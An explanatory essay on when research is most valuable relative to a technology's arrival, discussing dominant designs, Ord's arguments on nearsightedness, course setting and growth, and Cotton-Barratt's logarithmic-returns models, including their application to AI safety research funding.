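# How the value of research depends on when it is done relative to a technology's arrival

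## What does it mean for research to come early or late?

Research on a technology can take place long before or long after the technology arrives. Engineers worked on flying machines for about a century before the Wright brothers flew, and engineers still study car safety more than a century after people began driving. The same amount of work can achieve very different things depending on when it is done. A year of early work may achieve nothing because nobody ends up building the design, and a year spent on the right design may also achieve nothing if the factories are already running and nobody wants to retool them.

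Anyone with a limited research budget must decide when to fund research as well as what to fund. A government might fund work on a future energy source now or in fifteen years. A charity worried about a danger several decades off might hire researchers today, or save the money and hire them when the danger is closer. These choices are easier to compare if we take a fixed amount of research labour, such as one researcher working for one year, and ask how its value changes depending on when it is done.

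### How a technology takes its form

The usual picture of how technologies mature goes back to James Utterback and William Abernathy. In *A dynamic model of process and product innovation* (1975), they tested whether the kind of innovation a firm produces is related to the stage its production process has reached. Using existing data on successful innovations in five industries, they found the pattern they expected, though they conceded that adapting the data to the test limited what they could conclude. The best-known part of the picture, the "dominant design", came slightly later. Murmann and Frenken trace it to publications from 1978 in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006).

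Roughly, a technology starts as an idea, passes through a period of competing designs, settles on one dominant design, and then comes into wide use. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes the last three stages, beginning with firms that already have something to sell. While designs compete, products are crude, expensive and unreliable. Makers do not yet know what users want, and research is spread over many approaches. Then one design turns out to suit a broad class of users, and rivals have to copy it or leave the market. After that, firms compete mostly on price. They buy specialised machinery and improve the product in small steps. Any large change is very costly, because altering one part of the product means altering the process that makes it.

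Cars followed this pattern. By 1902 the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electric motors. Between 1905 and 1909 Ford developed, built and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, in a workshop with general-purpose tools. This work led to the Model T, and within fifteen years Ford was making two million engines of that single design a year. Small improvements can still add up at this stage. Another of Utterback's examples is the DC-3 airliner of 1936. No major innovation in commercial aircraft design followed until the jets of the 1950s, but refinements to the DC-3 concept cut operating costs per passenger-mile by a further half.

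Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, followed the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over long periods and found that, where patents did not interfere, a single standard generally followed a technical breakthrough. The breakthrough version itself never became the standard, which counts against aiming research at the first version to appear. Other scholars would restrict the theory to complex assembled products. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, dispute the theory's account of competition, since firms often change strategy or go under long before a dominant design emerges. Their objection is mainly about what drives firms out, and it does less to undermine the claim that many designs narrow to one, which is the part that matters for the timing of research.

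### Form, arrival and the deadline

The *form* of a technology is the working principle and main design that people will actually use to build it. Murmann and Frenken use the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term "operational principle" for the way a technology's parts interact to do its job. An aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from a separate propeller or jet engine, while a helicopter gets both from its rotor. George Cayley proposed the aeroplane's principle in 1809, when the main alternative was flapping wings.

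Knowing the principle still left many design choices open. Murmann and Frenken reproduce a reconstruction of the choices that early glider builders explored, such as the number of wings, their shape and the placement of the tail. The options along its nine dimensions combine into 12,960,000 possible gliders. So a technology's form becomes clear in stages, and which stage matters depends on the research. Somebody studying exhaust fumes needed to know that petrol would beat steam and electricity, which was clear by 1902. Somebody studying the vibration of eight-cylinder engines needed to know that the V-8 would become the dominant engine layout, which only happened in the 1930s.

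*Arrival* is the point at which the technology is used widely enough to have the effects in question, such as road deaths or cheaper freight. It usually comes after the technology's form is settled, but not always. People were driving steam and electric cars before petrol cars became the standard.

Research is *early* while nobody can confidently tell which form of the technology will win. It is *late* from the last stretch before the form becomes clear until a deadline, which is the arrival date minus the *lead time*, the time between finishing a piece of research and having its result in use. After that deadline it is *too late* for the technology's first users, though it may still help later ones. These periods don't correspond to a set number of years, so five years before arrival could be early for a phone app and too late for a nuclear power station.

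The first of these dates may be hard to recognise when it arrives. Anderson and Tushman count a design as dominant once it has held more than half of new sales for at least four years, and they think it can be identified only in retrospect. Utterback cites George White's more hopeful view that dominant designs can be recognised early by signs such as removing a basic technical constraint without adding a new one. If Anderson and Tushman are right, researchers cannot be sure at the time whether their work is early or late, which makes it hard to follow advice to wait until just before the technology's form becomes clear.

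### Total, marginal and counterfactual value

Suppose a hundred researchers work on a problem for ten years and solve it. The total value of their research is what the solution is worth. Its marginal value is what one more researcher-year would have added. The marginal value can be tiny even when the total is enormous, because research tends to have diminishing returns, with each further unit of work on a problem achieving less than the one before.

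*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a rule of thumb for problems of unknown difficulty. The chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work *x*, so the gain from one more unit of work is roughly proportional to 1/*x*. A researcher-year added to a total of ten therefore raises the chance of success about ten times as much as one added to a total of a hundred. The total *x* includes all the work people will do before the solution is needed, not just the work they have done so far.

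The counterfactual value of a piece of research is what it adds beyond what others would have done anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner than we otherwise would, which is often far less than the value of the information itself. Häggström (2014) quotes and largely endorses this argument in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. If somebody else would have found the result five years later, and nobody has a use for it during those five years, the discovery added nothing.

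A commenter on Häggström's post tested this on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a roughly century-old result about matrices that Google's early page ranking relied on. The theorem could have arrived fifty years later without harming Google, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. The commenter complained that hardly anyone can tell in advance which of these situations they are in. This objection is fair, and for pure mathematics it looks close to decisive. People researching a particular technology can at least estimate, however roughly, when it will arrive.

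Häggström himself raises a stranger difficulty, using the example of two groups that announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that anyone else would have needed another ten years to prove it, and that a second proof adds nothing to the first. If either group had been absent, the proof would still have appeared that day, so each group's counterfactual value is zero, yet together they brought the proof forward by a decade. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, collects similar cases and prefers to measure contributions by the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. On that measure, each group gets credit for five years.

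A simple counterfactual comparison is still the right guide for one researcher choosing between two dates, because it shows what the choice changes. It misleads when people use it to assign credit, or when several researchers make the same calculation at the same time and each leaves the problem to the others.

### Four factors and an invented example

What, then, makes a researcher-year worth more at one date than at another? Most of the arguments come down to four factors. One is how relevant the work is to the design that wins. Another is how easy progress is with the tools of the day. Then there is how much others would have done anyway, and finally the chance that somebody adopts the result in time. If each is a number between 0 and 1, and *B* is the benefit of a result that is in use from arrival, a crude formula for the expected value is

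*V* = *B* × relevance × ease × (chance that nobody else would have done it in time) × (chance of adoption in time)

Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, which isn't quite right. For example, having many other researchers will both improve the tools and make any one person's contribution more replaceable. But the approximation is good enough to show how the date matters.

As an example with made-up numbers, imagine a new kind of home battery that will arrive in year 20. It could use any of five chemistries, and it will become clear in year 12 which one it will use. The batteries sometimes catch fire, and a prevention method would avert 1,000 fires if it were in use from arrival. A researcher has one year to spend looking for such a method. Testing it and refitting the factories would take another four years, so the research has to start by year 15 for the method to be ready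 on arrival.

| Work starts in | Relevance | Ease | Not done anyway | Adopted in time | Expected fires averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Year 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Year 15 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Year 18 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 |

In year 0 the researcher has to choose one battery chemistry out of five, with poor instruments, and others have two decades to find the same thing. By year 10 only two chemistries are left and the instruments are better. In year 15 the chemistry is known, but the manufacturers have their own teams working on the problem and the schedule leaves no room for delay. In year 18 the work is easiest but nearly worthless, because the batteries will go on sale without it.

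The same researcher-year is worth over twelve times as much in year 10 as in year 0, but that ratio depends on the assumed relevance and lead time. If the researcher works on a fireproof cabinet that suits any chemistry, relevance is 1 throughout. Year 0 then rises to 24 fires and year 10 to 120, and the gap shrinks to a factor of five. If we instead keep the relevance values in the original table but building regulations stretch the lead time from four years to twelve, work begun in year 10 or later misses arrival. If its chance of adoption in time drops to 0.02, none of the three later dates is worth more than two fires, and year 0, at 4.8, becomes the best choice.

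### The disputed claim

The claim at issue is that research done shortly before a technology's form becomes clear is worth more than the same amount of research done earlier. The claim is about the value of an extra researcher-year, so it can be true even if somebody should start early. It also applies only to work on the problem itself, and the best time to train researchers or work out which problems deserve attention may be different.

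Utterback suggests something similar for firms. Early on, uncertainty about users and technical approaches lowers the expected value of research spending. Later, the cost of change cancels out the gains. He thinks the benefits "probably reach a maximum" somewhere in between. This is a hypothesis about commercial returns, though, and a firm's profits can peak at a different time from the benefit to everyone else. The industries Anderson and Tushman studied offer some indirect support, since most of the technical progress they observed came in the period of competing designs, before a standard emerged. But this finding is about total progress, so it doesn't show how much research went into that progress or how work done before the breakthrough would have compared.

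The dispute began separately in two fields. Science-policy researchers in the United States raised it in the 1960s, when two studies, Project Hindsight and TRACES, traced finished innovations back to the research behind them. Writers on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) began discussing it in 2014, when Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that, other things being equal, a unit of work on such a risk is worth more the later it comes. A year later, Cotton-Barratt argued that, all else being equal, we should prefer earlier work. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because they hold different things equal. Ord's argument rests mostly on work becoming more relevant as the danger gets closer. Cotton-Barratt's rests on the possibility that the danger arrives soon, before many other people have had time to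 work on it.

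## Which research gains value as a technology takes shape, and which loses it?

In the battery example, a researcher who starts in year 0 has to bet on one of five chemistries, and so should wait. A researcher who compares the fire risks of all five doesn't have to bet, and should start early. The comparison is most useful in year 0, while manufacturers can still avoid the most dangerous chemistry, and nearly useless by year 12, when the choice has been made.

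In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to determine in general which work should wait. He covered every kind of labour that might reduce existential risk, including fundraising and recruitment, so his categories need some adapting to fit research on a technology.

### Nearsightedness

Ord says we are nearsighted with respect to time. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He prefers later work because we can fit it to the danger more precisely as the danger gets closer.

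Ord's example is a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI wasn't the most pressing risk, that her part of the problem wasn't the important part, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thinks she left herself open to bad luck that she could have avoided by doing the work later, though he doesn't blame her for failing to foresee any of this.

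He later lists four ways in which early research can lose its value. It may address the wrong risk, it may take the wrong approach to the right risk, others might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. For research on a technology, the first two correspond to studying a technology that never arrives or a design that loses out to another.

Early research can be worth much less than late research even if no single loss is severe, because the losses multiply. Suppose late research suffers none of the four losses, and each one alone would cut the value of early research to 56%. All four together would cut it to just under 10% (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098), and two would cut it to about 31%.

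Nearsightedness explains only why early research may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach. Poor tools and duplicated effort would reduce its value even with perfect foresight. Duplication can also reduce the value of late research, since problems often attract more people as they get closer. If early work is twice as likely as late work to be something nobody else would have done, the duplication factor becomes 2 instead of 0.56, and the combined value rises from a tenth to about a third (0.56³ × 2 ≈ 0.35).

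Nearsightedness barely affects some work. Ord gives the examples of money, political influence, earning potential and people willing to speak up for a cause, all of which can go towards whatever turns out to matter. Some research is similarly flexible. A standard way of measuring how fast a battery fire spreads is useful whichever chemistry is adopted, and so is the fireproof cabinet, whereas an additive that stabilises one particular chemistry is useful only if that chemistry is adopted. Work on the additive therefore gains a lot of value as the form of the battery becomes clear. Work on the measurement method gains hardly any, except insofar as better instruments make the method easier to develop.

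### Course setting

Ord contrasts nearsightedness with four effects that favour early work. One is course setting, work that decides or corrects what later effort will go into. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from turning round early than late. In his example, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) might be building up a large supply of specialists in one risk when they would be better off with people who could work on several.

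Suppose fifty researchers will spend twenty years on an approach that is only a fifth as productive as the best alternative. A review that moves them to the better approach after year 5 improves the remaining 750 researcher-years, while the same review after year 15 improves only 250. Each of those researcher-years gains four-fifths of its potential value, so the early review is worth 600 researcher-years of work on the better approach and the late one is worth 200.

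However, the people doing the early review are nearsighted too. If the late review would pick the right approach 90% of the time, the early one is more valuable only if it is right more than 30% of the time. That threshold is low, but it assumes that a mistaken review does no harm, when it could move people off an approach that was working.

The advantage of an early review also shrinks in a field that is growing fast. Suppose there are five researchers for the first fifteen years and two hundred for the last five. The review after year 5 then affects 1,050 researcher-years, and the review after year 15 affects 1,000. The reviewers may as well wait until they know more, unless the early years determine what the two hundred specialise in. If they have all trained in the wrong speciality, a review in year 15 can't easily redirect them. The case for early course setting is much better in that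 situation, which is the one in Ord's example.

At least one movement has benefited from correcting its course. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how a small group of funders of the conservative legal movement in the United States criticised their joint strategy and changed it. Muehlhauser credits their success to the change, but he looked at the case only briefly, and it doesn't show how much an earlier correction would have been worth.

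### Self-improvement

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean work that makes a person or organisation better at whatever they do afterwards. His main example is a university degree, which makes sense to take early in a career, when there are more years left to use what it teaches. He also includes better time management, political influence and, for organisations, anything that makes collapse less likely.

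Suppose a researcher has a thirty-year career, and one year of training would raise her output by 10% from then on. If she trains in the first year, she gives up one year of research and gains the equivalent of 2.9 years over the remaining twenty-nine. If she trains in year 21, she still gives up one year but gains only 0.9 over the remaining nine, so she would do better to skip the training.

Ord restricts the category to lasting improvements that need little upkeep, and the example shows why. If the benefit of the training fades by 10% a year, even training in the first year adds only about 0.95 researcher-years in total, less than the time it took. A student who spends four years mastering a technique specific to one design also loses much of the benefit if a different design wins, so early training should mostly be in general skills such as statistics or experimental method.

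### Growth

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. In Ord's simplest case, somebody works for an hour, invests the pay at a real return of a few percent, and buys twice as much labour two or three decades later. This holds if researchers' wages stay flat in real terms. If wages rise by 2% a year and the return is 3%, it takes about seventy years for the fund to buy twice as many hours.

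Movement building, or persuading other people to give time or money to the cause, can grow much faster. New members recruit others, so Ord expects exponential growth, perhaps at double-digit percentages a year, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. He thinks one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of labour later on. Reaching that in twenty-five years would take steady growth of about 20% a year. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an example from his own life. He and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. This is a real example of compounding growth, but he chose it knowing that it had worked.

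Movements also stop growing. If a movement starts with ten people, grows by 20% a year and levels off at 1,000, one extra founding member brings the plateau forward by about six months and adds roughly 500 person-years of labour. But all of that extra labour comes before the plateau, and none in the final years, when nearsightedness is mildest. Ord suggests treating such growth as self-improvement when the plateau will last a long time. His example is an organisation that goes from raising \$10,000 a year to raising \$1,000,000 a year and stays there. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or become more likely to fall apart.

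Bioethics is probably the best historical example of early growth work proving useful. According to Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser, American doctors largely neglected medical ethics in the 1960s, and theologians and philosophers took it up full-time. Philanthropists spent roughly \$10–20 million on institutes, workshops and fellowships from the late 1960s through the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. None of the 94 medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required one in the first two years.

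Muehlhauser suspects that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he admits this is hard to know. He also thinks the funders got lucky. The early centres produced scholarship from the start, so bioethics isn't a pure case of recruiting first and researching later.

### Serial depth

Some work has to be done in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord thinks deep and novel research might be like this. If so, starting earlier avoids the diminishing returns of having many people work in parallel at the end.

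Suppose a safety method requires ten discoveries, each of which builds on the one before and takes five researchers two years. Five researchers who start twenty years before the deadline will finish on time after 100 researcher-years of work. Twenty researchers who start five years before the deadline also put in 100 researcher-years, but they'll finish only two discoveries if extra people can't shorten a step. If the method is useless until it is complete, the late group's work won't be of any use by the deadline.

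When a chain really is this long, the need to start early outweighs nearsightedness. The early group might have only a one-in-five chance of working on the right design, but that is better than no chance. They can improve their odds by starting with steps common to several designs and leaving the specific ones until later, though the order of the steps won't always allow this.

Of these effects, Ord is least certain about serial depth. As evidence that it is common, he mentions *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book about why adding programmers often fails to speed up a software project. But the examples he knew from the business literature had a time scale of a couple of years at most. If research is similar, serial depth is a reason to start some work before the last year, but it gives little support to starting twenty years ahead. Decades have sometimes passed between research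 and its use, but those delays include years when nobody was working on the next step, so they overstate how long the steps had to take.

Serial depth is also the only one of the four effects that directly favours starting early on the problem itself. The others favour recruiting, training or planning.

### How large are the effects?

Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that doing specific research now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later, and that using labour now for growth, or to find a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. These are his own judgements, which he doesn't derive from data or a model. He ends the essay by saying that quantitative models might reveal more.

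He doesn't say whether the factor of ten compares early growth work with late research or with early research. In the first case, early growth work is worth at least a hundred times as much as early research. In the second, it is worth about as much as late research, and an organisation would have no strong reason to prefer recruiting now to saving its researchers' time for later. His advice to emphasise recruiting and planning first and specialist research afterwards is reasonable in either case, but far more urgent in the first.

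A year later, Cotton-Barratt collected some guesses about nearsightedness. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute how much better aimed present-day safety work would be if human-level AI came within twenty years than if it came in twenty to seventy years. Five people answered without discussing it first, and their ratios were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The person who said 0.5 apparently thought that work on the more distant problem was better aimed.

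These ratios are lower than Ord's figure might suggest. Suppose the value of research falls by the same percentage with each year of distance and reaches a tenth for a problem 45 years away. Work on a problem ten years away would then be worth about six times as much as work on one 45 years away, which is twice the highest guess. The comparison is loose, because Ord's tenth also includes duplicated work and poor tools, and five colleagues at one institute are not a representative sample. Still, they knew the argument, and most of them seem to have thought that aim gets worse only slowly with distance.

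The community that first raised this question has not settled it. In January 2026, Toby Tremlett reopened the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts a copy of the essay, by asking whether the past decade should have seen more community growth at the expense of research. The written replies contained opinions but no measurements.

### What hands-on work adds

Within days of the essay's publication, in July 2014, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to it and gave several reasons for doing at least some direct work sooner. One was that people learn things from concrete research that they can't learn from any amount of planning. The commenter compared this to agile software development, in which programmers build something small, see how it works and then decide what to do next.

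This objection bears directly on nearsightedness, because time alone doesn't make a problem clearer. In the battery example, people learn which chemistry will win because firms spend twelve years building and testing cells. One researcher can wait for them to finish, but if everybody waits, the answer is as unclear in year 12 as it was in year 0. So waiting works well when a large industry will develop the technology anyway, and much less well for a danger that nobody else is studying.

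Early research can therefore be worth much more for what it reveals than for what it contributes directly to the solution. Suppose there are five possible approaches, one of which will work, and a field spends two researcher-years on each. Only two of those ten researcher-years go into the right approach. But if the results raise the chance of choosing the right approach for the next hundred researcher-years from 20% to 50%, then on average thirty more of those hundred will go into it.

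The same commenter argued that a movement needs interesting research to build itself around, because doing such research attracts people who want to do research, while only talking about it attracts people who like to talk. Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser found some support for this in two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics (preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates in both fields put popular outreach ahead of much of the scientific work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, and he thinks the resulting hostility plausibly stunted their growth. His review was quick, and both fields might have struggled anyway because their technical goals were so ambitious, but the cases suggest that recruiting before there is much research to show can backfire.

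Research on a problem may itself attract more research. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models of this effect, raising the total work ever done on a problem by 1% leaves that total 1% higher from then on. One more researcher-year adds 10% to a field that has had only ten, but 0.1% to a field that has had a thousand. Cotton-Barratt thinks the model's assumptions are probably unrealistic and deliberately leaves out the direct value of the work. An anonymous participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread doubted that AI safety research grew this way but thought that cultured meat research might.

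Early research also produces a community of researchers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if AI arrives late, the community built by direct work aimed at an early arrival can move to other problems.

The commenter also worried that a movement may disband, or its members may lose interest, before the labour they were saving up gets used. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point, that unforeseen events can ruin long preparations. If a movement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 28% chance of lasting twenty-five years. This risk lowers the value of recruitment and training more than that of research, because a published result can outlive the group that produced it. On the more modest reading of Ord's figures, where early growth work is worth ten times as much as early research, an annual risk of about 9% over twenty-five years would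 cancel the advantage. That rate is high for an established university department but not obviously too high for a new movement.

The commenter's last point was that someone who excels at research or recruiting should probably do that work. Ord's factor of ten can only describe a typical person, so somebody who is more than ten times better at research than at recruiting would be right to ignore it.

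### Does early research need an indirect justification?

Ord had anticipated several of these objections, as the commenter acknowledged. He grants that some early specialist research may be needed to find out whether a risk is credible or which parts of it matter. Early research might also make a subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, and it can help with fundraising, since a movement is hard to keep going if everything remains abstract. But he thinks these cases are consistent with his overall picture, because early object-level research, when it is worthwhile, is worthwhile for its effect on course setting, self-improvement and growth.

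This is a convincing reply to the points about learning and recruitment, and it helps in choosing between projects. If early research is meant to inform later research, a field should try several approaches briefly, publish the results and favour experiments that could change people's minds. It should be wary of spending ten years on the details of one design. The commenter takes a similar view later in the thread, saying that investigation isn't wasted if people share it publicly and don't get stuck for too long in a narrow area.

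Ord's conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because the same experiment can be both object-level research and course setting. Telling people to do less of one and more of the other may therefore not change what they do. The practical disagreement is then about how many such experiments a field needs before it has learned enough, and Ord's essay gives no way to estimate that.

His answer also leaves out serial depth, even though he had given it as a reason to start some research early. The first discovery in a chain of ten is object-level research, and it needs to come early because the other nine depend on it, even if it attracts no recruits and changes nobody's plans.

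Early object-level research is also a hedge against the technology arriving early. In a note he later added to the essay, Ord accepts this point of Cotton-Barratt's as a "major additional reason" for such research, and says that the effect can be large. This reason doesn't depend on guiding or recruiting later researchers, who may have no time to do the work if the technology arrives early.

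## Is early research worth more because few people are doing it?

If the home batteries in the earlier example went on sale in year 8 instead of year 20, only a handful of people would have worked on preventing fires by then, and one more researcher might make a real difference. This is the reasoning behind Cotton-Barratt's hedge against early arrival. The model that supports the hedge doesn't support the broader claim that early research is worth more because the researcher starts before most others. In the model, the value of research depends on how much work people will have done by the deadline, and a researcher who starts early may still end up as one of thousands.

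### Why returns are roughly logarithmic

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt considers problems so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate the work they need even to within a factor of ten. His examples include economical fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an old unproved claim about prime numbers. He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, and that anything less produces no part of the solution.

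Since nobody knows the order of magnitude of the difficulty, he treats every order of magnitude within the plausible range as equally likely. Say that a way to prevent battery fires could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. There is then a one-in-three chance that it takes between 10 and 100, the same chance that it takes between 100 and 1,000, and the same again for 1,000 to 10,000. If the range runs from *a* to *b*, the chance that *x* units of work are enough is

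*P*(*x*) = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

and one more unit raises that chance by about

1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

In the battery example ln(*b*/*a*) is about 6.9, so every doubling of the total work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 50 to 100 or from 2,000 to 4,000. One more researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100, and a wider range of possible difficulties would lower that number. The Pareto distribution, another way of expressing ignorance about the difficulty, also gives a gain proportional to 1/*x*.

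The formula shows how little difference one contribution is likely to make. If battery fires are estimated to take 950 researcher-years to solve and others are expected to put in 900, another 100 would raise the chance of a solution by only 1.5 percentage points, given the uncertainty above. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) warns against relying on the single estimate and concluding that those 100 would be enough. Cotton-Barratt replied that a single estimate can also mislead in the other direction, because people who estimate that a problem is far out of reach ignore the chance that it is easier than they think.

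The model fails when people know something definite about how hard the problem is. For example, if any solution must include a testing programme that takes 1,000 researcher-years, the first 999 have no chance of success, and returns only start to look logarithmic some way beyond 1,000. This complicates the case for working on neglected problems, because a field can be so small that one more person won't bring it close to the minimum.

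Returns can also be logarithmic across a whole field. For example, a field might have 30 equally useful problems: ten that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. Researchers who do the easiest first would spend about 10 researcher-years on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. In an essay on fields with many problems, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic whenever the problems' difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

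### Why taking the easy results first doesn't help

The *x* in the formula is the total work done by the deadline, so an extra researcher-year turns failure into success only if the difficulty lies just above the total everyone else would have reached. Whether that researcher-year comes first or last makes no difference, as long as all units of work are equally useful and nobody changes their plans in response to the extra work.

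Early researchers can choose the easiest problems, but that alone doesn't make their work worth more, because it leaves harder problems for everyone else. Suppose there are five problems that need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 researcher-years, and other people will put in 15 researcher-years before the deadline. If an early researcher spends a year solving the easiest problem, the others will solve the next three in 14 researcher-years and have one left for the hardest. If she waits until the end, the others will solve the first four and she will spend her year on the hardest. Either way, the field ends up with four solutions and a sixteenth of the work on the fifth, so she adds no more by working early, even though she solves a whole problem herself.

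A field that is small today isn't necessarily neglected, because many more people may join it before the deadline. If ten people are working on a problem now but the total will reach 10,000 researcher-years by the deadline, an extra year of work today is worth about 1/10,000 on this scale. Estimating the value of early work therefore requires a forecast of everyone who will contribute by then, including people who are still at school.

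Things change somewhat when a solution has no deadline and is useful as soon as somebody finds it, as with a malaria vaccine. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) covers such cases. Extra work then brings the solution forward. If 1,000 people are working on the problem when the solution arrives, one additional researcher-year at any earlier point will have brought it forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If only ten people are working on it at that point, the extra year will have brought it forward by about five weeks.

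In Cotton-Barratt's model, work in a small field is valuable partly because the answer may come soon, before the field grows. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes annual spending of \$5 billion, benefits of \$1,000 billion a year and an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. With those rough numbers, an extra dollar spent now produces about \$22 of benefit. The calculation doesn't apply to a method for preventing fires in batteries that nobody has started selling, because finishing the method ten years before the batteries go on sale prevents no more fires than finishing it just in time.

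### What makes an early start worth more

The cancellation depends on three assumptions, none very realistic: that early research doesn't change how much research others do, that a researcher-year achieves as much when many people are working as when few are, and that everyone knows roughly when the deadline is.

Early work can attract more work. If one early researcher-year persuades others to contribute three more before the deadline, it is worth about four times as much. Late work can attract people too, but they have less time to contribute. Early work can also put people off. A funder who sees that somebody has answered the easy questions may decide that the remaining ones are poor value and spend the money elsewhere. If each early researcher-year displaces half of another, its value falls by half. Cotton-Barratt accepts that early work could have either effect but, lacking data, assumes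 for simplicity that it has neither.

Crowding is a separate problem from running out of easy results. When many people work at the same time, two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment or have to wait for the same test chamber. Suppose crowding is severe, so that a field's yearly output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. The fifth researcher then adds 0.24 units of output, nearly five times the 0.05 units added by the 101st. If output instead rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.8, the fifth researcher adds less than twice as much as the 101st.

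Crowding is most extreme when research steps must be done in sequence (serial depth), because extra people in the same year then add nothing. More generally, an extra researcher adds more in years when few others are working on the problem, but those years don't always come at the beginning. After a boom, when funders have lost interest and most of the researchers have left, fewer people may be working in a late year than in an early one.

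The third assumption matters most for Cotton-Barratt's argument. Consider a field that starts with five researchers and grows by 25% a year. It will have done 41 researcher-years of work after five years and about 1,700 after twenty. If there is a 10% chance that the deadline falls in year 5 and a 90% chance that it falls in year 20, then work done at the start counts in both cases, while work done in year 10 counts only in the second. On the 1/*x* rule, a researcher-year at the start is worth

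0.1/41 + 0.9/1,715 ≈ 0.0030

and a researcher-year in year 10 is worth

0.9/1,715 ≈ 0.0005

The early researcher-year is worth 5.6 times as much, and over four-fifths of its value comes from the scenario with an early deadline, which has a 10% chance. If that chance is 1% instead, the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times. Someone who is sure that the deadline is twenty years away gets no advantage from starting early, at least for this reason.

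### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt applied this reasoning to AI safety in 2015. Both of his models compare two kinds of safety work a researcher could do now, one in case human-level AI comes within twenty years (*S*, for soon) and the other in case it comes in the fifty years after that (*L*, for later). Neither model compares working now with working later, although a strong result in favour of *S* is a reason not to put off the work.

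In the first model, extra work has no effect on how much others do. The value of work on *S* relative to work on *L* is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present work on it will turn out to be, and *r* is the total relevant work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

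The second model is the one from the previous section in which extra work attracts more work, so that a 1% rise in the total lasts. With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it is 1% of a hundred researcher-years or 1% of a million. The date of the deadline therefore drops out, and so does the size of the future crowd. All that matters, apart from the probabilities, is *h*, the work that people have already done, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

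*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied all the numbers. The relevance ratios are their guesses about nearsightedness from the previous section. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion. The figures for total work and past work come from five estimates each, made without a discussion.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
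|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | Probability, soon against later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) | Relevance of present work, soon against later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) | Total work by the time of need, later against soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) | Work already done, later against soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the later problem is four to five times as likely. The second model gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes extra work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the soon one. Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the models err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

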